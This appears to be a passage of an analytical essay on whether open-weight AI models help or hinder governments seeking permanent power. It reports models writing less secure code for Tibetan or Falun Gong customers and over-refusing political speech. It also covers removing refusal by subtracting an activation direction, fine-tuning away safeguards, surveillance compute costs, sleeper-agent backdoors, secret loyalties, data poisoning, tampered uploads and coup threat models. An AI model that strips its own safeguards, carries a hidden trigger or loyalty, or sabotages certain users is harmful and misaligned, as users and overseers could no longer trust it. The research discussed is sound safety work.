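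A secret police force that downloads an open model owns it as completely as any other user does. Supporters of open models want people to have this independence. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) argues that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and that this could one day be the difference between free yeomen and corporate serfs.

Published weights also spare a government the cost of training a model and let it change how the model behaves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning can get around an open model's safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safeguards from the 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

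A year later, Andy Arditi and colleagues published a method that needs no further training. They gave chat models a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the long lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. They then subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The result was a single direction in these numbers that was closely tied to refusing. If x is the list of numbers at some point in the model, and r is that direction scaled to a length of 1, they replaced x with

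x − (x · r) r

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the part of its internal activations that points towards refusal. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tests this on 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights. All of them then refused far fewer requests and otherwise worked almost as well as before. Customers of a closed model can't do this because they have no access to its weights or activations.

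### Reading a whole country's messages

Rulers have always needed many people's help, and those people sometimes refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the Forethought researcher gives the example of Ghana, where widespread discontent led a military government to hand power back to a more democratic one. He argues that sufficiently capable AI could let a ruler replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers used to need. He told 80,000 Hours that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy emerge because countries gained from having educated, free citizens, and that AI may reverse this.

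Surveillance used to take a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of around 16 million, and they still couldn't read everything. A government using a small open-weight model could come much closer to doing so.

Suppose that a country has 40 million people and its security service intercepts 1,000 words a day from each of them, or about 53 billion tokens a day. A model does about two calculations per weight for every token it reads, so a 27-billion-weight Qwen model does about 54 billion calculations per token. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 400 trillion calculations a second, which is enough to read 640 million tokens a day. The service would therefore need about 83 chips, which would cost about $6,000 a day to rent at $3 per chip per hour.

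The service would first have to get the messages, which is difficult if people use good encryption. It would also have to deal with mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, the police would receive the names of 40,000 innocent people each day. A second, more careful reading could shorten the list, but the government would still need people to make the arrests.

A ruler who uses an open-weight model to read ordinary messages only needs it to understand them well enough, even if others have better models. The ruler's copy can therefore do this for years without an update, just as a dissident's old copy can keep translating. The ruler has to compete with the people being monitored only if they start writing in ways that the model misunderstands.

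A company that hosts a closed model might notice if a security service sent it 53 billion tokens of private messages a day. If the model's weights are open, the service can run it on its own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

### Llama and DeepSeek in China's army and police

The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a chatbot that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Two of their three institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders, and they hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. According to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), they said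 that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or whether the chatbot had been put into service.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told the reporters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in a model's original training. She had an interest in playing the matter down, but so little data can't add much knowledge. It can still change a model's behaviour and style, and Llama 2 already supplied the general ability to read and write.

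Pomfret and Pang also found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Another paper described "intelligence policing", in which Llama processed large amounts of data to help police make decisions. All three papers describe research or possible uses, and none proves that an army or police force relied on Llama.

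The licence for Meta's Llama models prohibited military use and espionage, and Meta called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the ban is hard to enforce because anyone can modify a model once Meta has released it. Meta would also struggle to sue the Chinese army or cut off its access to the models.

Three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT appeared, Meta said that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. On the same day, Scale AI, an American data company, announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for planning operations and analysing intelligence. The licence now allowed the US military, but not the Chinese military, to use Llama, although both could download it. Meta later extended the permission to several allied governments.

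In a February 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had come across a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to edit sales material and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to search sites such as X, Facebook and Reddit for talk of protests about China in Western countries and report it to the Chinese authorities. The tool itself apparently ran on a version of Llama. The operators' sales documents claimed that Chinese embassies and intelligence agents received its reports, but that is weak evidence that the government had bought the tool.

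The developers had used OpenAI's closed service for help with their code, so OpenAI was able to discover the project and close their accounts. Nobody could disable their copy of Llama, though. A more careful group would have used an open model for the programming too and left no trace with any American company.

Chinese institutions moved to domestic models soon after DeepSeek-R1 came out. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen Chinese army procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters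 couldn't establish whether all the products it had read about existed. Police departments in several Chinese cities also announced they had installed DeepSeek on their own servers for tasks such as searching case files and drafting documents.

These uses are weak evidence of the effect of open release, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. If it had kept its weights private, the government could still have ordered it to install the model on army and police computers. Foreign weights helped China more in 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese models were weaker.

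The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI*, from December 2025, describes AI at every stage of China's criminal justice system, from policing to courts and prisons. It also covers state-backed work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which would make it easier to monitor what those minorities say. Open weights are well suited to languages with relatively little written material, since fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. But much of the system the paper describes consists of cameras, databases and specialised software, which China had been building since long before Llama was released.

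### Russian uses of Qwen and Llama

Russia is a better test because it has skilled programmers but far fewer advanced chips than China or the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. In December 2024, the Russian bank T-Bank released T-Pro, a version of Qwen2.5 with further training in Russian. T-Pro is a commercial product, but it shows how a country that American suppliers exclude can get a good model in its own language.

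In 2024, a Russian propaganda network called CopyCop was using OpenAI's models to rewrite news articles with a political slant. The security company Recorded Future, which links the network to Russian military intelligence, reported in September 2025 that CopyCop had switched to uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, running on its own servers. The network had added about 200 fake news websites so far that year. OpenAI could close the network's accounts, but Meta could not switch off models running on the network's servers.

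In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malicious software in emails to government officials and attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. On a victim's computer, the program sent plain-language descriptions of tasks to a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which turned them into commands for collecting information and copying documents. The hackers used a copy of Qwen on the servers of Hugging Face, which could have blocked them, so using an open model gave them little independence in this case. They could easily have moved the model to their own server.

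CopyCop's system and the hackers' were both used in practice, unlike those in the Llama papers from China. But writing fake articles and short commands takes little skill by 2026 standards, and neither system comes close to making anyone's rule permanent.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is a clear example of a closed supplier refusing a government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed in February 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk,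 which bars military contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation two to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model from doing work the department considered authorised.

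The judge's reasoning explains why a military might prefer open weights. A department that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the next update will change which requests the model refuses. It can also run the copy on a classified network or in a vehicle with no internet connection.

The government still had other AI suppliers after the refusal. OpenAI had received a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had received contracts with the same ceiling in July. Within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. It said that the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Davidson told AXRP that companies might have little bargaining power if a president demanded models without safeguards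 and could choose among several companies.

The more AI suppliers a government can ask, the less likely it is that all of them will refuse. If each supplier independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a request, the chance that all refuse is 24 per cent with four suppliers and about 3 per cent with ten. If a good enough open-weight model exists, the government doesn't need any supplier to agree.

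A refusal can still cause delay. In late September, seven months after the dispute began, the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems. A few months could matter a great deal to someone trying to seize power before an election, but would matter little to a government that expected to rule for decades.

When a company refuses a government's request, the public can also learn what the government wanted. Because the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic for fewer limits on Claude, and Anthropic objected, people learned about the request in February. If officials had been running an open-weight model on their own servers, they would not have needed to ask anyone outside the department, and the public might never have heard about it. Employees could still leak the plan, but a company with lawyers and a press office is harder to silence than one employee.

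The government has more reason to choose an open model now than it did in February, because Meta and Amazon have since published much stronger American ones. Nvidia and many other companies noted in an industry letter in July that open-source software already supports US military systems, so the military's engineers know how to work with it. An open model would still be some months behind the best closed ones, which would hardly matter for reading messages but could matter a lot in a war.

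### Amodei's two fears

In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people more thoroughly than before. He wrote that whether those models are open is irrelevant, and that the most dangerous one might be a model that the Chinese government trains in secret and gives only to its army, for drones, and to its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

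This argument is persuasive for a state that can train its own models. If China's government has a private model that is better than anything on a public hub, neither a new release of Llama nor a ban on such releases would change the government's power. But the argument doesn't apply to a ruler who has no such model. He may get his best AI from a public website, and then it matters very much whether developers publish their weights.

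Amodei's other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and here he thinks open models may be more dangerous than closed ones. He also rejects the industry letter's view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years.

He proposes keeping powerful chips out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would make it harder for China to overtake the United States, but they would also slow the Chinese developers who publish many of the best open models. Opponents of an American government seeking permanent power would depend on those models.

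Safety tests could do little to stop a government from using an open model for surveillance. A tester can check whether a model helps to design a virus, and a developer might leave out the relevant knowledge. Modular training, which Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on, might make that easier. But a developer can't remove a model's ability to summarise a stranger's letters for the secret police and keep its ability to summarise leaked files for a journalist, because both tasks need the same skills.

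In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells models to the US government and defence customers. The firm says Anthropic is arguing that AI is dangerous in the hands of the wrong state, which may be good American policy but isn't a safety argument. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic had just lost military business by refusing its own government. Still, all three of Amodei's measures would leave the US government with the strongest models, and they would do little to restrain it if it sought permanent power.

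### Sharing access before a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It warns of AI systems loyal to one person, openly or in secret, and of a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI. To prevent exclusive access, it recommends sharing those capabilities with several independent parties.

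Without publishing a model's weights, a developer could let a legislature, the courts and several government agencies use its best current model. That model would be newer than any open one, and foreign dictators would not get access to it. A leader seeking permanent power would presumably cut off the shared access on the day he took over, but downloaded copies of an open model would keep working. Shared access is therefore more useful than published weights for preventing a takeover, but less useful for resisting one that has already happened.

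Open release doesn't solve the problem of whom military robots obey. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a president who has the armed forces buy robots that obey only him. He can argue that the chain of command has always worked this way, and he needs no exceptional AI to advise him. His opponents might have equally good models, but they couldn't install them on the robots, because the government controls the hardware. A supreme court could use its own copy of Kimi K3 to draft a ruling against the president, but it couldn't make the military's drones obey the ruling.

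Davidson suggests using two companies' systems in the same robot, so that one controls it and the other can shut it down. An open-weight model could be the system that can shut the robot down, and an outside body could inspect its weights. But the government would have to agree to this before a crisis, while it still accepted limits on its power.

Open models could also help plotters who don't yet hold office. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that open models will eventually be able to carry out cyberattacks, and that a smaller group will then be able to cause targeted political disruption. Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who found that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that everyone else supports it. On this account, even a tenth of an army can win if it seizes the radio stations and nobody contradicts it. A model that produces convincing fake statements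 from generals would help the plotters. The loyal side could use a model to help expose the fakes, but it might have only a few hours to do so.

Davidson said relatively little in the AXRP interview about whether developers should publish weights. When discussing bioterrorism, he said that preventing open release beyond some level of capability might or might not ever become necessary, depending on how far ahead closed models are and how quickly people build defences. He considers AI-enabled coups a more important risk than AI-enabled bioterrorism, and put the chance of such a coup in the United States at very roughly 10 per cent. Someone who shares this ranking should hesitate before giving up the reserve to reduce the danger of bioterrorism, but only if open copies make a coup harder to carry out or easier to reverse.

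### Greenblatt's limits on release

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to weigh such harms and benefits in June 2025 in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. He guessed that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million. That average is equivalent to an extra chance of about 0.33 per cent a year of a pandemic that size.

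Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits of publishing were probably larger. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings, which may help them prevent AI systems from escaping human control, a risk he put at about 30 per cent. Releases also show the public what AI can do, which he believed would make it harder to carry out a coup with AI. He was too unsure of these benefits to campaign for release.

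His argument about coups differs from the reserve argument because it depends on voters, journalists and officials understanding AI before anyone takes power. It would still hold if every copy disappeared afterwards. The argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2025, since more than a billion people now use AI and the public has learned a great deal about it from closed models.

Greenblatt expected publication to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about 1.5 times, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the best closed models have probably passed the first threshold, at least inside a company with plenty of computing power. Open models are only months behind on most tests, so by Greenblatt's standard their developers may soon need to stop publishing the strongest ones, or may need to already.

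He thought companies and governments would probably not want to publish models that capable anyway. But Meta published Muse Spark Open, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon published Ergo between October and December 2026, so there is little sign so far that developers will stop voluntarily.

### Smaller models and later releases

Developers could try to give challengers more of the benefit by publishing only small models. One reader of Greenblatt's post looked for safety research that used the full DeepSeek-R1 and found very little. Researchers mostly used models with 8 or 32 billion weights. Greenblatt replied that researchers also used 70-billion-weight Llama models and would probably move to larger ones.

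A size limit on openly released models would take more from governments than from individuals, since a government with a data centre could otherwise run thousands of copies of a very large model. But it would also hurt the foreign hosts and universities that challengers might rely on, and it wouldn't prevent surveillance, because a model with 27 billion weights is enough for that.

Another possibility is to publish large models later. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favours open models that are a year or two behind the frontier, so that people can prepare for new dangers. It would require developers to wait before publishing weights if open models catch up, so that others could first use the models to improve their defences. When it appeared, a lag of a year or two could be described as the status quo, but most estimates are now well under a year.

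If the length of tasks models can do doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates, then delaying open release by a year would mean the best closed model could do tasks 4.5 times as long as a newly released open one could. This would put challengers at a disadvantage against a government that had the newest models. The delay would hardly affect a ruler who only wanted to read his citizens' messages, because last year's model can do that too. It would mainly help with defense against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a year of preparation could save many lives.

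### Who gains in the three test cases

The table compares what each side gains from publication, assuming that developers keep releasing good open models.

| Entrencher | What the entrencher gains | What challengers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler of a mid-sized country | A strong model that no foreign supplier can monitor or switch off | At home, a model that works despite the internet filter; little for exiles, who can use better closed models |
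| The US government | Independence from companies that refuse, but no better capability | The strongest models that it can't cut off with one letter |
| An actor with worldwide reach | Almost nothing | Whatever they can hide and still run |

The fifth premise is weakest in the case of a mid-sized country's ruler. He has more chips than his domestic opponents and access to the country's phone networks, so the same open model is probably worth more to him than to them. His exiled opponents could have paid for a closed model anyway.

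A ruler seeking permanent power gains less from open release if someone would have sold him a model anyway. Davidson told AXRP that refusing to supply such rulers may only delay them, because China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. He thinks autocracies are at especially high risk because their leaders have already removed most limits on their power. But published weights would free such a ruler from depending on Beijing, which could raise the price of a closed model, read his officials' requests or switch the model off during a quarrel.

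If an American government tried to make its power permanent, open release would probably help its challengers more than it helped the government. The government could already use better models than the public has, by agreement or by force, so new open weights would add little to its abilities. Its opponents, however, could lose access to every closed American service in one evening. The main drawback of open release is that companies would be less able to obstruct the government by refusing to sell to it. The Pentagon dispute suggests that refusal had limited effect while other companies were willing to sell, though it did make the disagreement public.

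An actor with worldwide reach would have the best models and most of the chips, so it would have no use for openly released models. Open release would matter more before then, while other countries could still resist. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* asks what states with their own armies, hackers and computing power would do with open models a year behind the frontier, especially if they feared a permanent change in the balance of world power. Some of them might use the models to stop an actor that was trying to rule the world.

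Dictatorships would also have access to open models. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* gives the example of North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people, and describes this as a more central danger than what individual criminals might do. A foreign autocracy could use the same open model to resist a world ruler and to repress its own people, and no licence could allow the first use while preventing the second.

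## Censorship and hidden behaviour inside the copies

The reserve argument's sixth premise is that the copies can be trusted. Many of the strongest open models come from China, where the government tells developers what their models may say about politics. Challengers may therefore depend on models shaped by a government that some of them oppose. Developers anywhere could also secretly train a harmful behaviour into a model.

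### How a government's preferences get into a model

China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and retrain models that produce illegal content. CEIAS, a research institute, counts 611 services that had registered by November 2025. If a developer trains one model both for its Chinese service and for publication, the published weights may reflect these rules.

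Some of the influence comes from a model's training text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese documents, but the share was as high as 24 per cent among documents about political leaders or institutions. Censorship also removes text, so a model has little text to learn from when censors have erased a protest from the Chinese internet.

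Waight and colleagues then trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 further on state media. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the original model called China an autocracy, but called it democratic after training on 64,000 documents.

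Developers can also shape political answers later in training, by giving the model examples to imitate or rewarding some answers over others. This can teach a model to avoid a subject it has learned a lot about. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied the 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. On sensitive questions, the model often skipped its usual reasoning and refused. The researchers could still get it to describe the 1989 Tiananmen protests in detail, so training had suppressed the information without deleting it.

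A company can also run filters on its servers, separate from the model itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's official app monitors conversations and can interrupt or overwrite an answer. People who download the weights don't get these filters, but they do get any behaviour trained into the model.

### Measuring the slant in Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading and attributed to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack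 Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

That December, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking from a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with September's. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 included no censorship scores.

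CAISI's superiors had a political interest in its results. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study is consistent with its findings. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating most of them in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

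When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu found a much smaller difference on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that technical weakness wasn't the main cause. They caution that they can't prove regulation caused the refusals. They also accessed the models through APIs, so some refusals may have come from filters that a downloaded copy would lack.

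The slant persists in models newer than those in these studies. When Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, compared nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both English and Chinese.

How much this matters depends on who the challengers are. Someone investigating American defence contracts loses little if a model won't discuss Tiananmen, but a Uyghur exile writing a history would need another source. The slant can also affect unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

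### Code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that political training can also affect technical work. The American security company tested the full DeepSeek-R1 directly from its weights, which ruled out interference from the app's filters. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry or location. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these details, for 30,250 requests.

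When the prompt had no added details, 19 per cent of R1's programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

The Tibet figure on its own is weak evidence. Each combination produced 250 programs, so the number of flawed programs rose from about 48 to 68. Among 121 combinations, a few differences of that size could easily occur by chance. The broader pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. Another AI model judged the programs, and in a sample of 85 its verdict on whether the code was vulnerable matched a human expert's 91 per cent of the time.

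CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught R1 to sabotage anyone. Training on official positions may have led R1 to associate these groups with bad things in general, and that association may have affected its code. Either way, a Tibetan organisation using R1 would get less secure software and would probably not notice, because the flawed programs often looked finished.

### Slant in Western models

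Western models also have political biases, and some of them favour Beijing. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China in English and Chinese. In 75.3 per cent of comparisons, human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. Osmonbekov reports figures of 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o in a separate test. Messing found that every current model he tested still has this tendency.

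The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten commercial models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked the models, most of them American, for protest flyers and poems criticising governments. On average, they refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of requests about freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. The Board used few prompts and couldn't determine the cause.

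A Thai or Saudi dissident can't assume that an American model will be more helpful than a Chinese one. But Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) found that models mostly censor what is sensitive in their developer's own country. They studied 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. If that holds, challengers should be most suspicious of models made under the entrencher's control. Opponents of an American government could use DeepSeek for subjects that American models avoid, and opponents of the Chinese government could do the reverse.

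### R1 1776

People who hold a model's weights can also retrain it. In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to answer questions that China censors. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 censored topics. Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts about them, prepared factual answers and fine-tuned R1 on both.

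The company then tested the model on about 1,000 sensitive prompts. The original R1 had censored around 85 per cent of them, while human and AI judges rated all of R1 1776's answers as uncensored. R1 1776 scored within a few tenths of a point of the original on three language and mathematics tests, and 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with the original's 80.96 per cent.

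Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes checks for evasive or sanitised answers and for reasoning ability. Neither check would show whether the model still wrote less secure code for Tibetans. A model could also do well on the 300 topics the experts identified and still be slanted on one they missed.

Rager and colleagues looked for such topics in a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. Their method prompts a model to name subjects it avoids and then tests each one, so they don't need to guess the list beforehand. The model resisted censorship at full precision, but when they quantised it to 8 bits per weight, they again found refusals that matched the Communist Party's positions. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, and rounding can undo small changes. People with modest hardware usually run quantised copies, often at 4 bits, so they would have to test the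 version they use.

Retraining also takes far more memory than most challengers have. Ordinary fine-tuning of the full R1 would need nearly 11 terabytes, at 16 bytes per weight. But only one organisation has to do the work, and anyone can download the version Perplexity released under the MIT licence. Users of a closed service can't retrain the model without the provider's permission, and as *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out, they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from an outside filter.

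### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Censorship is fairly easy to find because testers know which questions to ask, but deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to detect. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a name, phrase or date. A model with a secret loyalty favours a particular person or organisation while appearing neutral. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al.) warns about secret loyalties, and someone could build one into a public model too. Such a model might overlook payments to one family when auditing a ministry's accounts, or leave a weakness in a messaging program that an opposition party had asked it to write.

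A copy running offline can't leak its users' information, but it can still give bad advice. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors that leak such information, but *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that there has never been solid evidence of this. That is only mildly reassuring, because current methods for finding backdoors are poor.

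Anyone with the weights can look at all of the model's billions of numbers, but nobody can yet work out from them how it will behave on every possible input. Testing covers only a tiny fraction of inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers for a hidden behaviour. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years, and the trigger might be longer or might be a situation with no fixed wording.

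In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers used the models' internal activity to tell almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. Users can run this kind of check on open-weight models but not on closed services, which don't give them access to the internals. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and one designed to escape the check might be much harder to detect.

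### Diluted poison

Even an honest developer's model can have a backdoor. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion weights write gibberish after a trigger phrase. An outsider could put such documents on websites and wait for a developer to collect them for training.

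Developers can screen data before using it, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking suspicious data separately can miss a hidden behaviour. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users mixed in, and the resulting model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, but never for other names. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

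Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple equation:

strength of the trait = a × task + b × trigger

Here the trait is answering in German, the task is listing numbers and the trigger is the name Michael. Task and trigger are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, with weights a and b respectively. In the poisoned data they always appear together, so the data determine only the sum of a and b. Training tends to put the weight on the task, so the model doesn't answer in German when someone named Michael asks for a short story. In the clean data, the task appears without the trigger or the trait, which pushes a towards zero. The weight then has to shift to the trigger, and the name alone is enough to produce German.

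The method also worked with a harmful trait, though less strongly. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tests under an instruction that invited cheating. With clean examples added, the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

These were small models, and the researchers mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single round of training, so the results don't show that challengers would strengthen an existing backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on clean data. But they do make published training data less reassuring. Someone auditing a fully open model such as Olmo could test each dataset separately and miss an effect that appears only when the datasets are combined. Outsiders can hardly audit the data behind DeepSeek's models, since Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds the company's description of its sources incomplete.

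### What a checksum can reveal

Someone can also tamper with a single copy after the model is released. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On a standard test, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

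Comparing the file's checksum, or cryptographic hash, with the original's would have exposed the change. But a matching checksum proves only that a copy is the same as the developer's original. If someone at DeepSeek had put a backdoor into R1, every faithful copy would contain it and pass the check. Quantised versions can't be checked against the original this way, because rounding changes the file's checksum. Their users have to trust whoever did the conversion or repeat it themselves.

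| Where the flaw entered | Copies affected | Whether the developer's checksum reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The original release | All of them, and possibly derivatives | No |
| One copy, after release | That copy and any made from it | Yes |
| A quantised or fine-tuned version | Copies of that version | No, because its checksum differs anyway |

### A thousand copies of one model

With a thousand independent holders, at least one copy will very likely survive, but the extra copies don't make the model any more trustworthy. Suppose a release has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If the challengers have only that model, the chance that every copy is flawed is 10 per cent, whether there are ten copies or a million. If they also have two other models, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 per cent.

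Models from different developers may not be independent, though, because many learn from the same web pages or from one another's output. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and the political effect on its code was often stronger than in R1. *Imprinting* (2026) found that a teacher model's willingness to accept harm can pass to a student even when the training examples contain no harmful requests or refusals.

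Censorship doesn't always transfer to a model trained on another model's output. Albergotti reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared its answers on 152 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair about China and the other not. The new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. CTGT tested only one pair of models and couldn't explain why the censorship didn't transfer.

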